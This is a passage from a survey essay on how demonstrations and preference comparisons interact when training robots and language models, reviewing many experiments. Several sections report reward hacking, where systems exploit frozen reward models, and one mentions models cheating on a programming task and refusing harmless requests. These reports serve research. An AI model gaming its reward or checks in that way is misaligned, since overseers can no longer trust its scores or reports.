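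In the other five games, demonstrations made no significant difference or did harm. The clearest harm was in Enduro, a racing game in which the expert averaged only 641 points, while the system reached about 1,600 with comparisons alone. Throughout training, part of the loss pulled the policy toward the expert's moves. When the researchers gradually removed this pull, performance improved in Enduro but got worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A language-model developer faces a similar choice in setting β, because the penalty preserves what the model learned from bad demonstrations as well as good ones.

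The automatic comparisons had the same weakness. They helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where exploration is difficult, but hurt in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy of sending the ball behind the wall of bricks.

Adding comparisons to imitation helped a lot. With only about 1,000 comparisons, the system beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and it played better than humans in Pong and Enduro. In Private Eye, however, adding ordinary comparisons to the demonstrations made the system much worse than imitation alone, unless it also had the automatic comparisons.

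Ibarz and colleagues also replaced the program with human contractors in some runs. The contractors' labels worked about as well in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Between 5% and 10% of their labels were mistakes, but the contractors' aims also differed from the game's. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no penalty for dying, and the system learned to be passive. Simulated users with a known reward can't make this kind of error, so experiments that rely on them probably overstate how well comparisons work.

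### Fresh comparisons and reward hacking

The Atari experiments also bear on whether comparisons should be drawn from the current policy's own behavior. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and used them to train new systems from scratch. The results were not significantly better in any game, and they were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new systems found behavior that the reward model overrated, a failure known as reward hacking, so the predicted reward kept rising while the actual score collapsed.

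The researchers found no persistent reward hacking when labeling continued during training. Once the system began to exploit a flaw, clips of that behavior appeared in the comparisons, and the labels corrected the reward model. The frozen reward models had learned from many comparisons, but the clips showed another system's play. This is a strong argument for on-policy comparisons, and it doesn't depend on the coverage theorems, most of which assume that the reward model has the right form.

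Picking questions by uncertainty didn't help Ibarz and colleagues. Like earlier researchers, they trained several reward models and asked about clips on which the models disagreed. This did no better than picking clips at random, and it slowed down training. The result doesn't refute the theory, because disagreement among a few networks is a much cruder measure than DemPref's information gain. But DemPref's large improvements from choosing questions well may not carry over to neural reward models, the kind that matters for language models.

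### When comparisons add nothing new

Automatic comparisons take no human time, but they add no information beyond the assumption that the demonstration was good. In *DIP-RL*, Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023) tested a reward function learned entirely from such comparisons. They collected 25 human demonstrations of chopping trees in the video game Minecraft, and every comparison ranked a demonstrated clip above one from the learning system.

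In its best episode, the system collected four logs, the maximum and the same number as the human players. On average, though, a simpler imitation method collected 13.8% more logs per episode. That method gives every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every other step a reward of 0. The difference could be chance, since the experiment used one task and a single training run per method, but there is no sign here that turning demonstrations into comparisons improves on using them directly. Comparisons have to come from new judgments to add information that the demonstrations lack.

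In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) also treated demonstrations as preferred to the system's own behavior, but they added separate comparisons and fitted one reward function to everything. They tested this method on two simulated walking robots, a lunar lander and a small grid world with a cliff, with 16 runs per condition. It beat the standard sequence of demonstrations first and comparisons second on all four. However, it also used rankings of the demonstrations from best to worst, which the standard sequence couldn't use, so joint training may not explain all of the improvement.

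The researchers also varied the mix of feedback while keeping the total amount roughly constant. Demonstrations alone gave the best results on the lander and one of the walking robots. Demonstrations plus comparisons were best on the other walking robot, and in the grid world the best mix also included examples of bad behavior. So replacing some demonstrations with comparisons didn't always improve results. That may be because the demonstrations came from a system trained on the true reward. Theory suggests that comparisons add less to demonstrations that good than to those from people who struggle with a keyboard and make more mistakes.

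### Robots built on large pretrained models

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Researchers now train these models much as they train language models. *STARE-VLA* (2025) fine-tunes two such models on demonstrations and then applies a DPO-style loss with the fine-tuned model as the frozen reference. Its comparisons pair a successful attempt with a failed one, so no person has to label them. *NORA-1.5* (2025) reports significant gains from DPO in simulation and on real robots, and its preferences also come from automatic scores. Both methods are closer to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks than to learning what a person wants.

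Human judgments are harder to use because people often care about several things at once. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of a robot that has to put toast on a plate. In one attempt it uses its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. People struggle to say which attempt was better overall, but they can easily say which was cleaner and in which one the robot kept hold of the toast.

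Their method lets people name such criteria in their own words and compare the two attempts on each. They started from demonstrations of mixed quality and compared this with imitation and with ordinary overall comparisons. Two simulated tasks gave very different results:

| Method | Placing two objects in the right containers, success rate | Placing a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, throughput |
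|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4% | 0.71 |
| Overall comparisons | 73–79% | 0.67–0.73 |
| Comparisons on separate criteria | 84% | 1.19 |

Overall comparisons provided nearly all of the improvement on the first task, and the remaining difference is within the margin of error. They added nothing on the second task, where the demonstrations were fast on the left-hand peg and slow on the right-hand one, so the robot had to combine the speed of one group with the target of the other. Separate comparisons for speed and position allowed it to do this.

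Torne and colleagues also tested four tasks on a real arm, including folding shorts and setting a table, with 20 attempts per method. Asking people to judge each criterion separately raised performance by an average of 38 percentage points over the next best method. For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of attempts and gave 1,477 answers, about five per pair. Each answer took about half as long as an overall comparison because people gave several answers per viewing. DemPref makes questions easier by choosing better pairs, but changing the question asked about each pair can apparently help at least as much.

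Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the recent experiment closest to the theory of coverage in *PrefPI*. They used π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model, to make a real robot arm pick up a cube and place it on a plate. The model never succeeded without further training, so they first fine-tuned it on 100 demonstrations. They then asked for behavior the demonstrations didn't show, such as lifting the cube much higher on the way to the plate.

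In each round, the robot makes a batch of attempts and the user selects the best ones. The model learns to imitate both the selected attempts and all the successful attempts so far, and the robot's next movements exaggerate the difference between the two sets. If the selected paths are slightly higher than usual, the next batch goes higher still. After three rounds and 150 labeled attempts, the maximum height of the cube had risen from 10.7 to 19.8 centimeters. In other runs, the robot nearly halved the time it needed and threw the cube 4.5 times as far, and it still succeeded in over 90% of attempts in most rounds.

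This doesn't contradict the formula in which the best policy gives only responses that the reference policy sometimes gives. Rho and colleagues' method has no fixed reference, because the set of successful attempts grows with each round and the original demonstrations matter less. Neural networks also generalize, so a model that has learned to lift a cube 12 centimeters can often lift it 14.

The simulations compared this method with others using the same number of labels. When the goal was well outside the policy's usual behavior, repeatedly imitating the preferred attempts changed the policy very little. DPO changed it more, but less than this method did. When the goal was to succeed at a task the policy already managed about half the time, plain imitation of the successful attempts was among the best methods. More elaborate preference optimization therefore seems to help mainly when the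 policy's usual behavior covers the goal poorly.

The final experiment varied the demonstrations. Two copies of π0.5 each learned from 100 synthetic demonstrations of carrying a bowl at an average height of 15 centimeters. Heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 centimeters in one set and only from 14 to 16 in the other. Both copies then received the same preference training for greater height. The copy with the more varied demonstrations reached about 24 centimeters and still succeeded more than 85% of the time. The other reached only about 20 centimeters, and its success rate fell to roughly 50%.

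Neither set contained anything close to the final heights, and the two differed only in variety, since the average demonstration was equally good in both. The wider set had about six times the variance in height, which is Kim and colleagues' measure of coverage. The test covers one task with three runs per condition, and the preference was simply for height, so it leaves out the ambiguity of human judgments. But it varies only the demonstrations, which none of the older robot experiments did as cleanly. It also suggests that demonstrations meant to prepare a model for comparisons should show a range of acceptable behavior, even if a narrower set would be just as good to imitate.

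## Language-model experiments: how much fine-tuning should come before comparisons

In language models, a little supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before preference optimization often helps a lot, and after that, comparisons tend to help more than further demonstrations. This is roughly what the roboticists predicted. But most of the evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that SFT teaches the model a format and makes good responses common enough to learn from.

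### Dividing a fixed budget

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, asked how a developer should divide a fixed number of training examples between demonstrations and comparisons. They did over 1,000 training runs with models under 10 billion parameters on four tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions, and solving grade-school math problems. The total number of examples ranged from 100 to 20,000. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the total, and the rest were comparisons for DPO.

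Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. With more examples, a larger share of comparisons worked better, often three for every demonstration. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, training on 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons) worked about as well as training on 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons).

That fits the robotics theory, though the scale is very different. In DemPref's simulations, a single demonstration was enough to make comparisons worthwhile, but the robot had only three or four numbers to learn.

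These budgets treat a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o produce the mathematics data, a demonstration cost about twice as much as a comparison, and they estimate a ratio between 1:1 and 2:1 for human annotators. They also tried ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Spending heavily on SFT was worthwhile only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. But on mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

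### Why DPO failed on mathematics without fine-tuning

With no SFT, DPO hardly improved the smaller models on any task. The larger ones eventually got better at summarizing and following instructions but made only modest progress in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT fixed it and improved results on mathematics by 15–20%.

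They then checked 50 answers by hand. The pretrained model often replied with a bare number, even when instructed to work step by step. After DPO on 10,000 comparisons, it wrote longer answers with some steps, but it didn't follow the required format and often rambled. On one problem about the price of a pair of boots, it repeated the same meaningless line over and over. A model trained on 1,000 demonstrations set out the steps properly but subtracted $5 instead of adding it. After further training on 9,000 comparisons, that model got the right answer, $104.

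Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that the penalty is to blame, because it keeps the model close to a pretrained model that rarely reasons in steps. But lowering β raised mathematics scores only slightly, and the formula for the best policy also suggests that the penalty isn't the main obstacle. At their usual β of 0.1, a reward difference of 2 would be enough to raise a response's probability from one in a million under the pretrained model to 99.8% under the best policy.

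The comparisons are a more likely cause. Both answers in each pair came from a Llama model that had already learned from 1,000 demonstrations, so both probably used the step-by-step format most of the time. Such pairs contain little information about whether to write steps.

A tenth of a 10,000-example budget is 1,000 demonstrations, the same number used to fine-tune the model that generated the comparison pairs. The comparisons were close to on-policy for a Llama model with that much SFT, but off-policy for the pretrained model. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the demonstrations and how much came from comparing responses that the model might itself give.

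### When a model can skip fine-tuning

If SFT mainly makes a model able to produce good responses, SFT should be unnecessary when the model can already produce every possible response. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, tested a task of this kind. They trained GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing.

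| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the gain from adding DPO to SFT amounts to about 73 of 40,430 questions.

DPO's good result by itself is unsurprising here because the task has only two possible answers, and each comparison just ranks the correct label above the wrong one. Feng and Yang's version of DPO also has no reference policy, so β is only a scaling factor. If z is the difference between the model's scores for the correct and the wrong label, SFT minimizes −log σ(z) and this version of DPO minimizes −log σ(βz). These losses are the same at β = 1.

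Open-ended text is a harder test. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) compares several training methods on models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters, with and without an initial epoch of SFT. DPO usually needed the SFT epoch. Without it, DPO often failed to beat a large model trained only with SFT.

A method called ORPO depended less on the starting point, but its loss includes the SFT loss on the preferred responses, so it still trains by imitation. Feng and Pilanci's own method, COALA, was competitive with both while using much less computation. However, it freezes the language model and trains only a small network on top of it, so its success is little evidence about whether the language model itself needs SFT.

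### What fine-tuning sets and comparisons leave alone

SFT also affects the opinions a model expresses. Bhatia and colleagues used 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty, to track these opinions during training. At each stage, a model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

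The researchers fine-tuned four models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and responses. On immigration, WildChat made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer, and most of the increase came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed that probability but made supportive answers 15 percentage points more likely. These shifts reflected the training data, since about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat are neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive.

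Preference optimization on two standard datasets usually moved these opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal. That description fits DPO, for which the largest change they report across three topics on one of the datasets is 13 points, but it fits PPO and SimPO less well. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, made support for action on climate change 20 points more likely, and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, made it 27 points more likely.

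In both datasets, the preferred and rejected responses mostly take the same position and differ in style. These comparisons contain little evidence about which opinions people want, so they should barely change a prior about those opinions. The small changes therefore don't show that comparisons are weak in general.

Bhatia and colleagues therefore made their own comparisons. They had another model write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts, and they trained models to prefer one side or the other. The table gives the percentage-point change in the probability of the preferred position for the Llama model trained on WildChat.

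| Topic and preferred position | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |

DPO could push the same model strongly in either direction, so the opinions that SFT sets are only a default. (The paper prints identical changes for its two models trained on Alpaca, so at least one of those sets of figures must be a mistake.)

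The differences between the algorithms are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the SFT model. But DPO is derived from the same penalized objective, and they gave it a higher β (0.1 instead of 0.05). They also gave DPO a learning rate 20 times as high as the other two algorithms', which alone could explain much of the difference.

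Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* provides similar evidence from much larger models. It compares the public versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with copies that received only pretraining and SFT. The two versions behaved very similarly in alignment dilemmas, in how often they refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones, and in how often they cheated on a programming task. The researchers hadn't expected this and don't claim that it holds for other families of models. The public versions also went through all the training that follows SFT, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preference comparisons.

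### When the demonstrations are poor

According to the robotics theory, demonstrations that share a fault make the learner confident in that fault. WildChat may be an example. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of its neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals, which GPT-3.5 tended to produce, and only 38% were balanced answers. A model trained on these examples learns to avoid the question, whether or not people want it to.

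Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, describe a more harmful case. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find security flaws in code, using demonstrations from a stronger model. One way to get such demonstrations is to have the stronger model analyze the code unaided and keep only the analyses that identify the right flaw. The other is to give it the correct answer and have it write an explanation. The second method yields a demonstration for nearly every piece of code, but the model trained on these explanations learned to invent flaws and even catalog numbers for them.

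Comparisons didn't repair the damage. Each test item is a pair of programs, one with a flaw and one with the flaw fixed, and the model has to judge both correctly. Without further training, it did this for 7.5% of the pairs. Two published methods that use such explanations and then preference optimization lowered this to 5.4% and 4.6%. With the filtered demonstrations, the model reached 15.0% after SFT and 16.9% after DPO. The published methods differ in other ways, but Li, Yu and Wang mainly blame the explanations.

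Removing the bad demonstrations may not be enough. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that filtering out examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it examines include negative emotion and confusion about dates. In Merker and colleagues' experiments, a robot with a short list of features can reset its belief about the feature people neglected, but a fine-tuned network has no single number to reset.

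### When fine-tuning goes on too long

Good demonstrations can also do harm if the model trains on them for too long. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and compared three stages of SFT:

| Amount of SFT | Training loss | Problems solved in one attempt | Problems solved at least once in several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
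| Too little | 0.178 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| 2 epochs | 0.111 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| 32 epochs | 0.002 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

The last column, a rough measure of coverage, rises and then falls. They next applied reinforcement learning, using a rule that checked the final answers. The model with 32 epochs of SFT had a slightly higher average score before reinforcement learning (10.0 against 9.1) but a lower one afterward (14.9 against 17.0).

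The SFT loss helps explain why. When each prompt has only one demonstration, the loss is lowest if the model gives that exact response every time. At a loss of 0.111 per token, the model has about a 2 in 10 billion chance of producing a given 200-token training response. At 0.002, the chance is about 67%, so the model has practically memorized the response. DemPref would become overconfident in much the same way if an engineer entered every demonstration 32 times.

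Memorizing the demonstrations didn't destroy what the model had learned from them. When Liu and colleagues averaged the overtrained model's weights with the original model's, the score after reinforcement learning returned to 17.0.

Several other experiments also favor stopping early:

- *EvoLM* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning adds less after many epochs of SFT, and also after SFT on more examples.
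- In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trains models to navigate screens, the model with one epoch of SFT started reinforcement learning with a lower reward but finished with the highest.
- *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) compares a small set of repeated examples with a more varied set. The varied set gave scores about 5% lower after SFT but about 6% higher after reinforcement learning.

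*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) is an exception. Reinforcement learning did poorly in its experiments until SFT had reduced the loss to about 0.16. Results peaked at a loss of about 0.05 and stayed strong as SFT continued. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also finds mixed evidence. Long SFT tends to help when it is the final training stage, but earlier checkpoints can be better starting points for reinforcement learning.

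None of these experiments used comparisons. The two that did, by Feng and Yang and by Li, Yu and Wang, point the other way:

| Study | Change in SFT | Later training and its signal | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 32 epochs instead of 2 | Reinforcement learning, automatically checked answers | Worse |
| *EvoLM* | Up to 32 epochs | Reinforcement learning, automatically checked answers | Smaller gains |
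| *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* | Repeated instead of varied examples | Reinforcement learning, automatically checked answers | Worse |
| *GUI Exploration Lab* | Up to 5 epochs instead of 1 | Reinforcement learning, task reward | Worse |
| *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* | 1,000 to 4,000 steps | Reinforcement learning, task reward | Better, then stable |
| Li, Yu and Wang | 5 epochs instead of 3 | Reinforcement learning, a judge model that knows the answer | 9.1% worse |
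| Li, Yu and Wang | 5 epochs instead of 1 | DPO, comparisons | 34.9% better |
| Feng and Yang | 9 epochs instead of 3 | DPO, comparisons made from labels | 0.28 points better |

Li, Yu and Wang's results are the most informative because the researchers applied both on-policy reinforcement learning and DPO to the same fine-tuned models. On-policy reinforcement learning uses only responses that the model generates, so it works less well when SFT makes those responses less varied. DPO trained on a fixed set of pairs, so it didn't need the model to generate anything.

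These experiments don't show that long SFT before comparisons is safe. Five epochs is far fewer than 32, and Li, Yu and Wang's model was still improving from SFT itself. The theory also predicts harm when the responses people compare come from the model itself and are nearly identical, but none of the experiments tests that case.

### How fine-tuning reduces variety

Even one epoch of fine-tuning can narrow the range of problems a model solves. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 100,000 worked solutions and had it try each test problem 16 times. Its average accuracy rose from 21.0% to 23.5%, but the share of problems it solved at least once fell from 64.1% to 55.5%. The model became slightly more reliable overall but stopped solving some problems it had occasionally solved before.

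Their remedy, PriFT, gives less weight to demonstration tokens to which the original model assigns low probability. One version weights each token by its probability under the original model. Another ignores a token if the original model puts more than half of its probability on more likely tokens. The model trained with the second version reached an average accuracy of 40.7% and solved 69.6% of the problems at least once.

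An earlier method, DFT, takes these weights from the model being trained, so tokens that start out likely get more weight, become likelier, and then get still more weight. DFT reached an average accuracy of 35.9%, but it solved only 53.9% of problems at least once, fewer than ordinary SFT did.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far each method moved a model from its original behavior, this time on medical questions. The divergence grew quickly with DFT and stayed much lower with PriFT. But it was also low with ordinary SFT, so staying close to the original model on average doesn't guarantee variety.

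They then applied reinforcement learning to an 8-billion-parameter model, again on mathematics and not with comparisons:

| Type of SFT | Average accuracy before reinforcement learning | Average accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.2% | 42.7% |
| DFT | 36.4% | 39.6% |
| PriFT, second version | 39.2% | 47.7% |

DFT went from leading ordinary SFT by 13 points to trailing it by 3. On a smaller model, DFT kept its lead in average accuracy but again gained much less than ordinary SFT. Variety in the demonstrations helped Rho and colleagues' robots in a similar way.

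PriFT trains less on the parts of demonstrations that are unlikely under the original model, which is strange if the demonstrations are meant to teach something new. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its value is less clear on tasks where the original model gives good responses low probability. The mathematics model could already solve 64% of the problems at least once, so it had less need to be shown new behavior than Ibarz and colleagues' systems did in the hardest Atari games.

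### Prior or starting point

Some of the evidence is mostly about getting training to work at all, and reveals little about people's preferences. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning hardly converged without SFT, because the pretrained model followed the task so poorly that nearly all its responses got low scores. SFT taught it the format, so that it produced reasonable responses to score. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calls SFT essential when a model doesn't know the task or can't generate enough good responses. Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics result fits this account, and so does GPT-2's success without SFT when it had only two answers to choose from.

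A prior over responses also makes responses reachable, so the two accounts overlap. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to produce reasoning that software can check, shows this unusually clearly. The SFT and DPO versions of its 4-billion-parameter model both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version alone solved only 25 more, and the SFT version alone solved 8 more. DPO mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, as expected if comparisons reweight the responses that SFT makes available.

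Bhatia and colleagues' results are better evidence for a prior, because format and reach can't easily explain them. A model can write a neutral answer about immigration as easily as a supportive one. The demonstrations still determined which it tended to give, and the tendency largely persisted until the comparisons contained clear evidence against it.

But this is a prior over responses, not a belief about what people want. Repeating a demonstration shouldn't make a correctly updated belief more certain, yet Liu and colleagues' model became far more certain after 32 passes over the same data. A belief about rewards should also reduce the number of comparisons needed, even when the model can already produce good responses in the right format. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on demonstrations in the same format, with only one set showing what people prefer,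 and counting how many comparisons each copy then needs. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, the demonstrations taught the format and the preferences together.

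## Language-model experiments: using demonstrations to learn the reward as well

If demonstrations contain information about the reward that sequential training leaves unused, joint training should produce a better model from the same data. Several experiments suggest it does, but the gains tend to be modest against a fair baseline. Language models wrote the demonstrations in all of the text experiments, so none of these experiments shows what human-written demonstrations would add.

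### How joint training works

Li and colleagues call their version of joint training Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). In AIHF, a reward function fits the demonstrations well if the policy that maximizes that reward minus the usual penalty would be likely to produce them.

Nobody can compute that best policy exactly for every candidate reward function, so the algorithm improves the policy and the reward function in turn:

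1. Improve the policy for a while with reinforcement learning on the current reward function.
2. Draw a demonstration from the data and a response from the improved policy.
3. Draw a pair of responses from the comparison data.
4. Adjust the reward function to favor the demonstration over the model's own response, and the preferred response over the rejected one. Then return to step 1.

The adjustment in step 4 is

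g = w · [∇R(demonstration) − ∇R(own response)] + [1 − σ(R(y⁺) − R(y⁻))] · [∇R(y⁺) − ∇R(y⁻)]

where ∇R is the direction that raises a response's score and w is the weight on demonstrations. The second half is ordinary reward-model training. The factor in front is 0.12 when the reward model already scores the preferred response 2 points higher, and 0.88 when it scores it 2 points lower, so the mistakes get most of the attention.

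The first half stops changing the reward when the policy matches the demonstrations. Suppose 80% of the demonstrations show response A and the policy gives it half the time. On average, the update raises A's reward in proportion to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Once the policy also gives A 80% of the time, the two terms cancel. With w = 0, only the comparisons affect the reward, as in ordinary RLHF.

Li and colleagues also tried two versions that use less compute and have no separate reward model. Direct AIHF adds an SFT loss on the demonstrations to the DPO loss on the comparisons. Self-Play AIHF replaces the SFT loss with a second DPO loss, which treats each demonstration as preferred to a response from the model itself.

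### Results with both kinds of data

For the small-model tests, Li and colleagues trained Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to be helpful and harmless. AIHF ended up ahead of RLHF at all three sizes. These are the average scores for the 1-billion-parameter model over three runs, always with 10,000 demonstrations:

| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
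|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Self-Play AIHF | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

AIHF did better with 5,000 comparisons than RLHF did with 10,000. Doubling the comparisons raised RLHF's score by 0.19 and AIHF's by only 0.02. The robotics theory predicts this pattern if demonstrations replace some of the comparisons. AIHF also beat RLHF at other ratios of demonstrations to comparisons.

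An automated reward model produced these scores, so they show only that this model rates AIHF's responses higher. The "demonstrations" were the preferred responses from a comparison dataset, with the rejected responses left out. A model wrote them and a person picked them, so the demonstrations and the comparisons both reflect people's judgments, and the experiment can't show whether people reveal something different when they write.

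Third, AIHF keeps updating the reward model as the policy changes, while standard RLHF fits it once. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari systems learned to exploit frozen reward models, so some of AIHF's advantage may come from the updating. Demonstrations usefully allow these updates without new labels, but that benefit is separate from any extra information they provide about what people want.

The 7-billion-parameter test used a fine-tuned Mistral model, 208,000 demonstrations from the UltraChat dialogue dataset, and 61,100 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. PPO was too demanding for the researchers' hardware, so the language model generated several responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the language model on that pair. The average score on six public benchmarks was 59.5% for the starting model, 63.2% for DPO, 64.3% for Direct AIHF and 64.8%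 for AIHF.

More than half of AIHF's lead over DPO comes from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, not what people prefer. The results table also lacks the most useful baseline, which would run the same online procedure with a reward fitted only to comparisons.

Direct AIHF is easier to compare with DPO, since it differs only in the added SFT term. But its average score fell from 64.3% to 63.5% as the weight on that term rose from 0.0001 to 0.01. At DPO's common setting of β = 0.1, the DPO loss initially pushes on a response's log-probability with a weight of 0.05, which is 500 times the smallest SFT weight. At that smallest weight, the SFT term probably taught the model little about people's preferences.

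The robot experiments used three simulated walking and running robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 preferences. AIHF started from a random policy and still beat RLHF and a DPO-like method, both of which started from a clone of the demonstrations. But Li and colleagues made the demonstrations better than the behavior in the comparisons. For the one-legged Hopper, the average reward was 3,560 for demonstrations, 3,025 for preferred behavior and 2,345 for rejected behavior. A reward function fitted only to the comparisons therefore had to extrapolate to behavior as good as the demonstrations, while AIHF's could be fitted to the demonstrations too.

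### Learning a reward from demonstrations alone

If demonstrations contain usable information about the reward, it should be possible to learn a reward from them without human comparisons. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with SFT and then runs much the same loop as AIHF. The reward model trains on pairs in which the demonstration is automatically labeled better than the current model's response. Reinforcement learning then improves the model, which generates new responses for the next round.

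The first experiment used 10,000 demonstrations to train a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. A GPT-4 judge preferred the small model's summaries to the demonstrator's 24% of the time after SFT and 33% after the extra training. The reward model also became better at predicting human choices in a separate comparison dataset. But the demonstrator was a 6.9-billion-parameter model already trained with RLHF on human comparisons, so the method may largely have recovered preferences that people had originally expressed by comparing summaries.

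The second experiment started from the same fine-tuned Mistral model that Li and colleagues used, with demonstrations from UltraChat. Two rounds raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 5.37 to 6.60 out of 10. The main baseline was SPIN, which also treats demonstrations as better than the model's own responses but uses a DPO loss with no separate reward model. SPIN scored 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after two.

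Because both papers tested their reward models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known better answers, we can put the results side by side. Li and colleagues trained the reward models in the first and last columns, and Zeng and colleagues trained the one in the middle:

| Category | Comparisons only | Demonstrations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 79.6% | 94.4% |
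| Difficult chat | 56.6% | 62.7% | 55.4% |
| Safety | 63.7% | 48.9% | 64.0% |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 87.9% | 76.8% |
| Average | 71.2% | 69.8% | 72.6% |

Rewards learned from demonstrations did much better on reasoning, and those learned from comparisons did much better on ordinary chat and safety. On safety, the reward learned from demonstrations was no more useful than guessing, which would score 50%. Its starting model had scored 62.2%, so training on dialogue made it worse. The two kinds of data seem to complement each other, although the two papers trained their models differently. A reward model fitted to both captured only part of the benefit. It scored 7.5 points higher on reasoning than the model fitted to comparisons, but no higher on difficult chat.

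PARED, the method of Wiliński and colleagues, is closer to DemPref because its reward depends on only eight chosen features: a response's length, another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, and how much it discusses each of several topics. A simple classifier uses these features to estimate the probability that a response is a demonstration rather than one the policy generated, and the log of that probability is the reward. As the policy changes, PARED refits the classifier on the policy's recent responses.

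They used 4,000 demonstrations that GPT-5.1 had written for adult or child users, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions. Another language model then compared each trained version with the original:

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| PARED only | 72.1% |
| SFT only | 79.0% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings | 73.8% |
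| SFT, then DPO, with demonstrations beating the model's responses | 82.0% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% |

So the same demonstrations improved the model again after SFT had used them. The helpfulness and harmlessness ratings alone don't explain this improvement, because maximizing them after SFT made the model worse. The margins of error for PARED and DPO overlap slightly.

Adding PARED to SFT also helped in two other settings, but another method scored higher in each. With a Gemma model, SFT followed by PARED reached 61.8%, while simply maximizing the ratings after SFT reached 75.9%. On a different set of prompts, PARED did better without SFT (71.7%) than with it (66.6%).

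PARED also shows how much it matters to keep updating the reward. The original classifier had learned to associate longer responses with demonstrations. When the researchers froze it and started from the SFT model, the average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The win rate was only 58.1%, well below that of SFT alone. With refitting, responses stayed near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, and freezing the classifier then lowered the win rate by less than a point. An engineer could find and remove this bad feature because the classifier used only eight, which isn't possible with an ordinary neural reward model.

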